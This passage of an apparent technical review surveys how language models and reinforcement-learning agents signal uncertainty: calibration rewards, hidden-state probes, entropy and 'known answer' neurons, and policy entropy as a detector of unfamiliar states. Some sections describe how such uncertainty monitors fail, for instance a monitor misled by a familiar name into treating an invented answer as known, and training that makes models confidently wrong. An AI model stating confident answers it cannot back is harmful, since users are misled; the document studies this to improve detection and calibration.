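If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest at c = p. With p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.40 for stating 100%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.24 for 60%. So the model does best by stating its true chance of success, if it can estimate it. Without the reward's first term, which is for correctness, a model could avoid every penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. With both terms, an answer stated with confidence p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

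CALIBER, a method from the company Cohere, asks for confidence twice. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a model's confidence before reasoning should estimate how often it solves the problem, while its confidence afterwards should concern the particular answer. During training the model attempts each problem several times. If it succeeds in four of ten attempts, the target for the first number is 0.4 every time, and the target for the second is 1 after the right answers and 0 after the wrong ones. Squared errors determine both rewards. On held-out mathematics problems, the second number gave these results:

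| Training | ECE, 7B model | AUROC, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | AUROC, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the answer format | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

After training only for right answers, models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The larger model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an excellent ECE, but its AUROC was barely above guessing, so its confidence was little more useful than a constant. CALIBER lowered accuracy by about one or two points compared with training for right answers alone. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report results,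 so all these figures are probably somewhat too favorable.

It is less clear that asking twice causes the improvement. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model's expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics was 0.024, slightly lower than with the matched targets. But the matched targets gave a lower ECE for both models on all three sets of questions from other fields, which is better evidence that asking twice helps.

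In those other fields, the 7B model's ECE after training was 0.093 on difficult science questions and 0.082 on trivia. On SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, its ECE fell from 0.720 to 0.296, but users would still see an average confidence of around 35% from a model that was right only 5% of the time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identify one obstacle to this kind of training. Before it begins, reasoning models state a few high values nearly all the time. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model actually tries. If πᵢ is the probability of stating the value cᵢ, uᵢ the expected reward for it and J the average reward, the push on that value's logit is

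πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Training barely pushes a model towards stating 30% confidence if it gives that figure only once in a thousand answers, even where 30% would be the best figure. After RLCR training, a Qwen3 model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

CalibSFT adds a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning so that the model practices giving the whole range of confidence values. For each training question, it samples 50 answers and sets each answer's confidence target halfway between the share that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, which still average 0.4 across the 50. It then draws equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the targets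 would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers but copies the reasoning only from right ones.

Adding this stage before RLCR lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge. It also lowered the ECE of four other reinforcement learning methods on both groups. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning made the percentages more realistic on average, reducing the ECE on the general benchmarks from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also made them slightly worse at identifying wrong answers, as the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

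## Does a network hold information about its uncertainty that its output does not show?

Language models often hold some information about their uncertainty that their output does not show, but usually not much. A small classifier that reads a model's internal activations can predict fairly well whether the answer will be right, sometimes before the model has written any tokens. But much of the information the classifier uses is already in the output probabilities, and its predictions often get worse on new subjects. Researchers have also found, by changing the activations directly, parts of language models that make the output more or less confident, or replace an answer with a refusal, without adding any knowledge.

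### Predicting right answers from activations

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The last layer's hidden state determines the logits, which softmax confidence reduces to one number. The hidden states may therefore contain information about the answer that the confidence doesn't reflect.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for this information. An engineer asks the model a few thousand questions, records the hidden state h at the end of each question, and marks the model's answers as right or wrong. The network stays frozen while the engineer fits weights w and an offset b so that

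probability of a right answer = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the two-class form of softmax. With weights of 1.5 and −2 and no offset, a question that produces activations of 1 and 0.2 scores 1.1, which σ turns into 0.75. Real hidden states have thousands of activations.

A probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly can use anything that makes questions hard, even if it is unrelated to the model's knowledge. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore includes a comparison probe that uses only the number of words in the prompt. If that probe does equally well, the hidden-state probe may be relying only on the fact that longer questions are harder.

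The best-known early result comes from Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, what share of them would be right. They added an extra output for this prediction and fine-tuned the whole network with it, so their method goes further than a probe. These are the AUROCs for separating questions the model usually got right from the rest:

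| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Even the model trained only on trivia did better than chance on every other task, though sometimes only slightly. Its calibration on new tasks was often poor, mostly because its predictions were too low. On arithmetic it ranked questions very well but had a Brier score of 0.194, which fell to 0.042 when arithmetic was added to the training.

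The predictions depended on more than the topic. When the researchers asked the model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had never included source material.

Such a score could still measure how hard a question is for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had learned from different text. They compared the models' scores on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.409 on the first set and 0.477 on the second. Each model therefore had some information about its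 own knowledge, but a difference of about 0.06 is small given that each model got every question right in one set and every question wrong in the other.

More recent probes leave the network unchanged. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe's score tended to be low. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes of this kind have more trouble with mathematical reasoning. This may be because the success of a long calculation can depend on steps the model hasn't yet taken.

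*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that whether a model knows the answer to a question can be predicted before it writes any tokens, with AUROCs of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 (8B), 0.92 for Gemma 4 (12B) and 0.89 for Gemma 4 (31B). Question length alone reached at most 0.58 and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60, so neither explains the result. But the test compares questions the model knows with questions it got wrong in all eight attempts, leaving out the doubtful cases in between, where a user would need the prediction most.

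### How much do probes add to the output probabilities?

A probe can look impressive when researchers compare it only with the model's answers and ignore the probabilities behind them. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although only half of them did. A linear probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument it had not been trained on.

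Most of the information was in the model's logits. Suppose "yes" and "no" get logits of 5 and 2 for a valid conclusion, and 4 and 3 for an invalid one. The answer is "yes" both times, but the margin between the logits is 3 for the valid conclusion and 1 for the invalid one. In the experiment, this margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe. But it was too high for valid and invalid conclusions alike, so it never fell below zero, where the answer would change to "no".

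Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off by one fitted number, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by lowering the margins. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and the margin 0.980, so the hidden state added almost nothing to the margin.

The hidden state sometimes contains more information about uncertainty than the output shows. In another test by Villuri and colleagues, the model had to check the final position of an ant after a few moves on a grid. The probe's AUROC was 0.70 and the margin's was 0.59. They also cite earlier work on factual questions, which found a relative gap of 40% between the knowledge in hidden states and the knowledge in token probabilities. The near-equality in the larger Qwen3 model may therefore be partly due to the yes-or-no format.

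In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much the predictions of probes overlapped with output confidence in 14 models. The probes predicted the loss on each token of ordinary text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Controlling for softmax confidence and the overall size of the activations removed an average of 60% of the correlation between the probes' predictions and the loss. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29, and to 0.21 when he also controlled for the entropy of the logits.

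The remaining correlation varied widely between models. In the Pythia family, three training runs of a design with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with a correlation of about 0.10, while six other configurations had between 0.21 and 0.38. In checkpoints from a model with the 24-layer design, the extra information formed early in training and then disappeared, even as the model's predictions kept improving. A probe that works on one model therefore may not work on another.

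Carmichael also reports that, on question-answering tasks, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed, with 20% of cases flagged. If the probe itself flagged that 20%, flagging as many answers at random would catch about one in five of the same errors, so the result doesn't by itself show that the probe is useful.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a stricter test. They built an error detector from the wording of the question and answer, token scores, agreement among samples and other available information, then measured how much adding hidden states improved it. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the detector also used the full text of the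 response. When the models had to recall the identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. However, the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen on this task, which left little room for improvement.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small benefit. Hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. The paper argues that a model's activations must contain the information behind a refusal, because refusing is the model's own decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model need not represent.

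### Neurons that set confidence

A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but the network may not use it. Researchers intervene on the activations to find out what causes the output to change.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that have large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. These "entropy neurons" work through layer normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size just before the model computes the logits. The neurons add to the hidden state in directions that barely affect the logits. This makes the hidden state larger, so the normalization shrinks everything in it, including the parts that the logits depend on.

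In a simplified version, normalization divides the hidden state by its length. Suppose the part that affects the logits has length 3 and, after normalization, gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. An entropy neuron then adds 4 in a perpendicular direction that has no direct effect on the logits. The total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after normalization the useful part has length 3/5 instead of 1. The logits become 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.54, while the order of the tokens stays the same. This is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1.67, except that the neuron's activation, and so the effective temperature, can differ from one token to the next.

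To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the experiment while preventing the normalization from responding. Preventing the response made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, in some cases nearly all of it. In LLaMA2 7B, fixing entropy neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely the most likely token. They found entropy neurons in five model families.

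Researchers also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the output towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little help.

Part of a language model's confidence therefore comes from neurons that have little effect on which token it chooses. Fine-tuning that changed these neurons could raise or lower the model's confidence in the same answers without changing its knowledge. Training shaped these neurons too, so the confidence isn't arbitrary. For example, when a passage of text repeats, entropy neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it doesn't.

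### Known names and invented answers

Other internal signals affect whether a model answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few active features from a large set, where each feature corresponds to one direction in the hidden state.

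Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity features was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and the song title "Turquoise Submarine", but not on LeBron James or "Yellow Submarine". The same features separated known from unknown entities for all four types of entity, and the ones that did this best were in the middle layers.

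The researchers then added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state x:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals became much rarer when the model's weights were altered so that no part of it could write in this direction. With the known-entity direction added, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it didn't know. Adding random features served as a control. These experiments show that the features influence refusals, though the added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

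*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar pathway in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question. Familiar names and topics activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow an answer. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it responds with an apology and a statement that it has no record of him.

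When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty. Both results support the proposed pathway, but it is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong compared with normal activity. The researchers also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

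The same pathway may explain how a model can confidently invent an answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, even though the model lacked the fact it was asked for. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the model refused to answer. A monitor built on them could therefore treat a wrong answer as known when its subject is familiar.

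### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If recognizing a name is not enough, one might train the model directly on its record of right and wrong answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models this way and examined what they learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. The test questions came from different categories than the training questions, such as ophthalmology instead of surgery.

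For each question they recorded two quantities. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favored:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With four options, of which A is correct, the two can differ greatly:

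| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Yax and colleagues put a linear probe at the end of each network and trained it, together with a small set of added weights, to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. The percentages the models stated before training had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions, while the trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison changes both the training and the format, so part of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of a written percentage.

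On medical questions, however, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions were about right when the model favored the correct option and far too high when it firmly favored a wrong one. Predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although true accuracy was often close to zero. The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

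This is probably because the arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. The held-out category was easy multiplication, and the training questions included easy addition and harder multiplication. On medical and academic questions, the arithmetic-trained models' predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The predictions of models trained on medical or academic questions followed consistency more closely on every dataset.

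Distance from the training data had a similar effect on individual questions. For more than 38,000 test questions, Yax and colleagues measured the average distance to the 100 most similar training questions. The further away a question was, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. The models' predictions also followed consistency early in training and accuracy only later. On the medical and academic datasets, this later improvement did not extend to the test questions.

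They interpret this as a difference between two kinds of self-knowledge. The concentration of a model's answers is a property of its own state and is available for any question. To predict accuracy more closely, the model has to learn from its past results which kinds of question it gets wrong, as an outside observer could. That knowledge is of little use in a field where the model has no past results.

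A probe at the end of the network may simply detect consistency in the nearly finished logits. When the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle, the average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but the predictions still followed consistency on medical and academic questions. The closer match to accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the output, but on multiple-choice questions an engineer can also calculate consistency from the option probabilities. On multiple-choice questions unlike its training data, the trained predictor may reveal little that the output doesn't already show. This may also limit what we can conclude from the transfer results of Cencerrado and colleagues, since a probe that follows consistency would also predict success on many new subjects.

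The results cover only small models, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and questions that need no reasoning. But the reason a consistency signal misses repeated errors applies beyond these cases. The top and bottom rows of the table contain the same probabilities in a different order, so they have the same entropy, and any score that depends only on consistency will be the same for both. Semantic entropy likewise cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Such a score can still be well calibrated, but only where consistent wrong answers are about as common as they were in the data used to train the score.

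## Does policy entropy show when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation?

Policy entropy is a weak sign of an unfamiliar situation, at least in a fully trained agent. It measures only how concentrated the agent's action probabilities are, whichever action they favor. In the most direct test, the entropy of trained agents separated new game levels from familiar ones with a median AUROC of 0.63, and the same measure did better near the start of training. Entropy also depends on training settings unrelated to what an agent knows, so comparing values between agents is of little use.

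### Why entropy might work, and where the reasoning breaks down

An agent usually starts out choosing its actions almost at random. As it finds out which actions earn reward in the states it visits, it gives them more probability, and its entropy in those states falls. It gets no such practice in states it never visits. If entropy stays high there, an engineer could use it to detect them. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, write the ideal case as

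H(π(s)) < H(π(s′))

for every state s from training and every new state s′. Some threshold would then separate the two groups perfectly, though they expected the entropies to overlap in practice.

This reasoning assumes that acting well means acting predictably, which is false wherever several actions are equally good. In the two-step task of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, described earlier, the agent earns its reward before its second choice, which it makes at random, with an entropy of 0.69. Every run succeeds, so treating each action's probability of 0.5 as the chance of success would give a Brier score of (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, while a forecast of 1 would score 0. More training would not help, because the policy is already optimal.

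Suppose a second agent takes the wrong action at the first step and then also chooses at random. Its run has certainly failed, but its entropy at the second step is 0.69 too. A robot that can pass a pillar on either side has a milder form of the same problem. Its entropy will be high at the pillar even on a route it has driven a thousand times.

The other weak point is that nothing forces entropy to stay high in new states. The same network weights produce the action probabilities in every state, so a habit from training can carry over. In the platform game *CoinRun*, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end and then played levels with the coin elsewhere. They ran competently to the end and missed the coin.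 In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a similar agent could ask for help when its action probabilities looked uncertain. It asked most often at the far right wall, usually after it had left the coin behind.

### The CoinRun test

Sedlmeier and colleagues also used CoinRun, but they changed the levels and left the coin at the right-hand end. They trained each agent on four levels for 2.5 million steps using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Only eight of the 40 training runs produced an agent that reached the maximum score, and the researchers discarded the rest, as a company would before putting an agent to use.

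They then let each of the eight agents play its own four levels and a stream of new ones, and recorded the game images. The task was to distinguish images of new levels from images of familiar ones. For comparison, they fitted three detectors to the familiar images. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They took a large reconstruction error as a sign that the image was new. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to separate the data from artificial outliers.

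| Detector | Median AUROC over eight agents |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first training update | 0.74 |
| Policy entropy of the fully trained agent | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |

After the first update, the AUROC of policy entropy ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. For the fully trained agents, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, and Sedlmeier and colleagues call this performance unreliable. Yet they write in their abstract that the method "reliably detects unencountered states". This seems too strong even for the early snapshot, because at an AUROC of 0.74, an image from a familiar level has higher entropy than one from an unfamiliar level about one time in four.

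The results fit the original reasoning badly. Entropy on the training levels fell as the agents improved, which Sedlmeier and colleagues count as confirmation. But if this fall made new levels stand out, detection should have improved with training, and it got worse. After one update out of 150, an agent has hardly begun to learn which actions are good. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network first learns general features of the images, which help to tell levels apart, and later concentrates on features that matter for playing well.

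An engineer could still use the finding by keeping the early snapshot and running it as a detector while the trained agent plays. But the entropy would then come from a network that isn't choosing the actions, so it could hardly count as the agent's own uncertainty. The evidence also comes from only one game, one algorithm and eight agents. And because the detector was tested only on whether it could tell that a level was new, low entropy on a new level would count as an error even if the agent played that level perfectly.

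Later work has cited the study more favorably than its results justify. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) cite it as showing that entropy is a useful uncertainty signal, and they let a learning agent consult a larger model whenever the agent's entropy is high. They measure the entropy of the agent's current policy, so the weaker of the two results becomes the relevant one as training goes on. But they warn that policies can "become confident without becoming competent". If the larger model gives bad advice and the agent learns to copy it, the agent's entropy falls in that state and similar ones, so it becomes less likely to ask for help there again.

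### Ensembles and later benchmarks

Disagreement among several networks, unlike policy entropy, does not rise just because two actions are equally good. Suppose five networks each estimate the Q-values of passing the pillar on the left and on the right, and all five put both at 0.9. A policy that chooses each side half the time has maximum entropy, but the disagreement among the networks is zero. In a state unlike the training data, their estimates for the same action might range from 0.2 to 0.9. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses this kind of disagreement between value networks to detect unfamiliar states.

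Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of random activations. They changed physical quantities such as gravity and tested the detectors on versions of each task in which the trained agent failed. Detecting these failures is closer to what an operator wants than detecting whether a level is new. On cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length. On pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.619, while dropout reached 0.727.

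These are the best results across many altered versions, so typical ones were lower. For example, the cartpole ensemble scored only 0.833 when gravity was ten times stronger. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro still prefer ensembles, partly because ensemble results varied least between trials.

In theory, measuring uncertainty in an agent's output should have advantages over measuring how unusual its input is. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an output signal need not raise an alarm when the input is new but the agent can handle it. An output signal might also catch a badly trained agent in familiar surroundings. Policy entropy is an output signal, but it loses part of the first advantage because it also raises alarms when the choice of action doesn't matter.

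Both kinds of signal have trouble with problems that develop over time. A smudge on a camera lens distorts every image in a similar way, as Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, observe, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly added fresh random noise at each step or changed a constant such as gravity. They generated noise in which each value depends on the one before:

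Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The noise is fresh at every step when φ is 0, and most of it carries over to the next step when φ is 0.95. Leading detectors, including ensembles that predict the next state, failed to detect a switch between these settings. DEXTER, a detector introduced in the same study, did much better by computing statistics over a stretch of observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An agent without memory computes its policy entropy from the current observation alone, so this entropy is unlikely to reveal such a change.

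*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a lunar landing game. Several detectors were good at spotting altered observations and sudden switches in conditions, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responds to actions remained hard to detect. Delays are probably hard to detect because each observation looks normal and only its timing is wrong.

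Mittag and colleagues compare scores after the onset of an anomaly with scores from undisturbed flights at the same time step. Otherwise, a detector could score well just because a craft near the ground looks different from one high up. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a similar effect could mislead anyone who tests entropy by comparing early and late parts of a run. Neither this benchmark nor the one from 2021 includes policy entropy, so the comparison with ensembles is indirect.

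### Entropy bonuses

Reinforcement learning algorithms often act on entropy directly. An agent that settles too early on one way of playing may never discover a better one, so engineers commonly add an entropy bonus to the objective:

average reward + c · H

The coefficient c determines how much the agent gains from keeping its options open. In a one-step task, the policy that maximizes this sum gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/c), where r is the action's reward. This is the softmax function with c as the temperature. For one action that earns 1 and another that earns 0, the best policies are:

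| Coefficient c | Probability of the rewarded action | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

All three agents have learned the same fact about the task, but one has more than a thousand times the policy entropy of another. An entropy threshold of 0.3 would flag the first two as unsure in a state they have mastered.

### Entropy collapse in language models

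With language models, engineers more often have to keep entropy from falling close to zero. The policy here is the model's choice of the next token. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems. The widely used algorithm GRPO samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

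Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured the average entropy per token. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200. When nothing in the training held entropy up, the two quantities followed a simple curve:

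R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the score would be 25% at an entropy of 0.6 and 43% at 0.2. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the score could not exceed b − a, or 50%. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

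Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since other groups saw different patterns with other models and training data. The relation also describes only runs without intervention. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable bonus to hold the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model near its starting value. Its score on competition mathematics kept rising and overtook that of the model whose entropy had collapsed, so it did not have to lose entropy to improve.

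Entropy falls mainly because training reinforces answers the model already favored. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. If rewarding the likely token raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If rewarding the unlikely token raises its probability to 0.2, entropy rises to 0.50. The first case is much more common in a model that is usually right. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model whose probabilities already match the rewards well will lose entropy for this reason under any policy gradient method. Some of the early fall in entropy is therefore justified.

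How far entropy falls also depends on how much training can raise a token's probability at once. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero under GRPO, mostly in the first 50 steps. PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20% since the model sampled the answers, so a token at 0.01 can gain only about 0.002, while one at 0.8 can gain 0.16. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit to 28%, which leaves more room for rare tokens, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the upper limit lowers entropy and finds that the matching lower limit raises it.

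Petrenko and colleagues show that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits in a way that slightly overstates their growth. Tokens then reach the upper limit too soon, and entropy falls further. According to *STARE* (2026), raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse.

Jin and colleagues also provide a rough check of the idea that training lowers entropy only on the kind of material a model was trained on. They trained their model on mathematics alone and measured its entropy on the text of various prompts. Entropy fell more on mathematics problems, as expected, but it also fell on prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. Prompt entropy barely predicted which problems the model would solve. Its rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.07 across three sets of mathematics problems.

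After training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed. The effect was stronger when the researchers pushed entropy down and weaker when they added an entropy bonus. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, attribute this overconfidence to a conflict between optimizing for accuracy and optimizing for calibration. When they trained the two separately, calibration improved and accuracy matched GRPO's.

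### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Some researchers have made low entropy the goal. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), the reward for an answer of T tokens is

R = −(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

where Hₜ is the entropy at token t. This needs no correct answers to learn from, which makes it cheap. It also means that a confident wrong answer earns as much as a confident right one.

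Such a reward can still raise accuracy for a while. If a model's most probable answer is right more often than its other answers, the model is more accurate when it always gives that answer. Rewarding only right answers also trains it to do this. Once the model always gives its most probable answer, its entropy falls to zero on every question, including those it always gets wrong.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three rewards of this kind on small Qwen models and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three lower policy entropy. Accuracy on mathematics problems generally rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level, but a model already specialized in mathematics kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and only a little came from better reasoning. Models that had already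 been through instruction tuning, and so had less entropy to lose, gained little or got worse.

The later decline may come from the loss of words such as "but" and "wait". A model tends to have high entropy where it might change direction, so a reward for low entropy discourages these words. Zhang and colleagues found that they became rarer during training. This kind of training is especially unsuitable if entropy is meant to be a warning signal, because it teaches the model to keep entropy low whether or not anything is wrong.

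### Comparing models and checkpoints

Lower entropy in one model than another, or in a later checkpoint than an earlier one, is therefore not evidence of greater knowledge. In Cui and colleagues' formula, a and b differ between models, so two models with the same entropy can have quite different scores. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares two methods of limiting the collapse. One ended with some of the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy of the methods tested, while the other kept more entropy but did not reach the best accuracy. Entropy can fall because the model has dropped its errors, varies its wording less, or has lost correct ways of solving a problem, and the average does not show which of these happened.

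The meaning of entropy can even differ between tasks during a single training run. As Jin and colleagues trained their mathematics model, its entropy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with its coding score and 0.63 with its instruction-following score, so lower entropy went with better coding but worse instruction following. Petrenko and colleagues report that final entropy is less informative about performance than the course of entropy over the whole run. Runs that differed in entropy only near the end performed about equally well.

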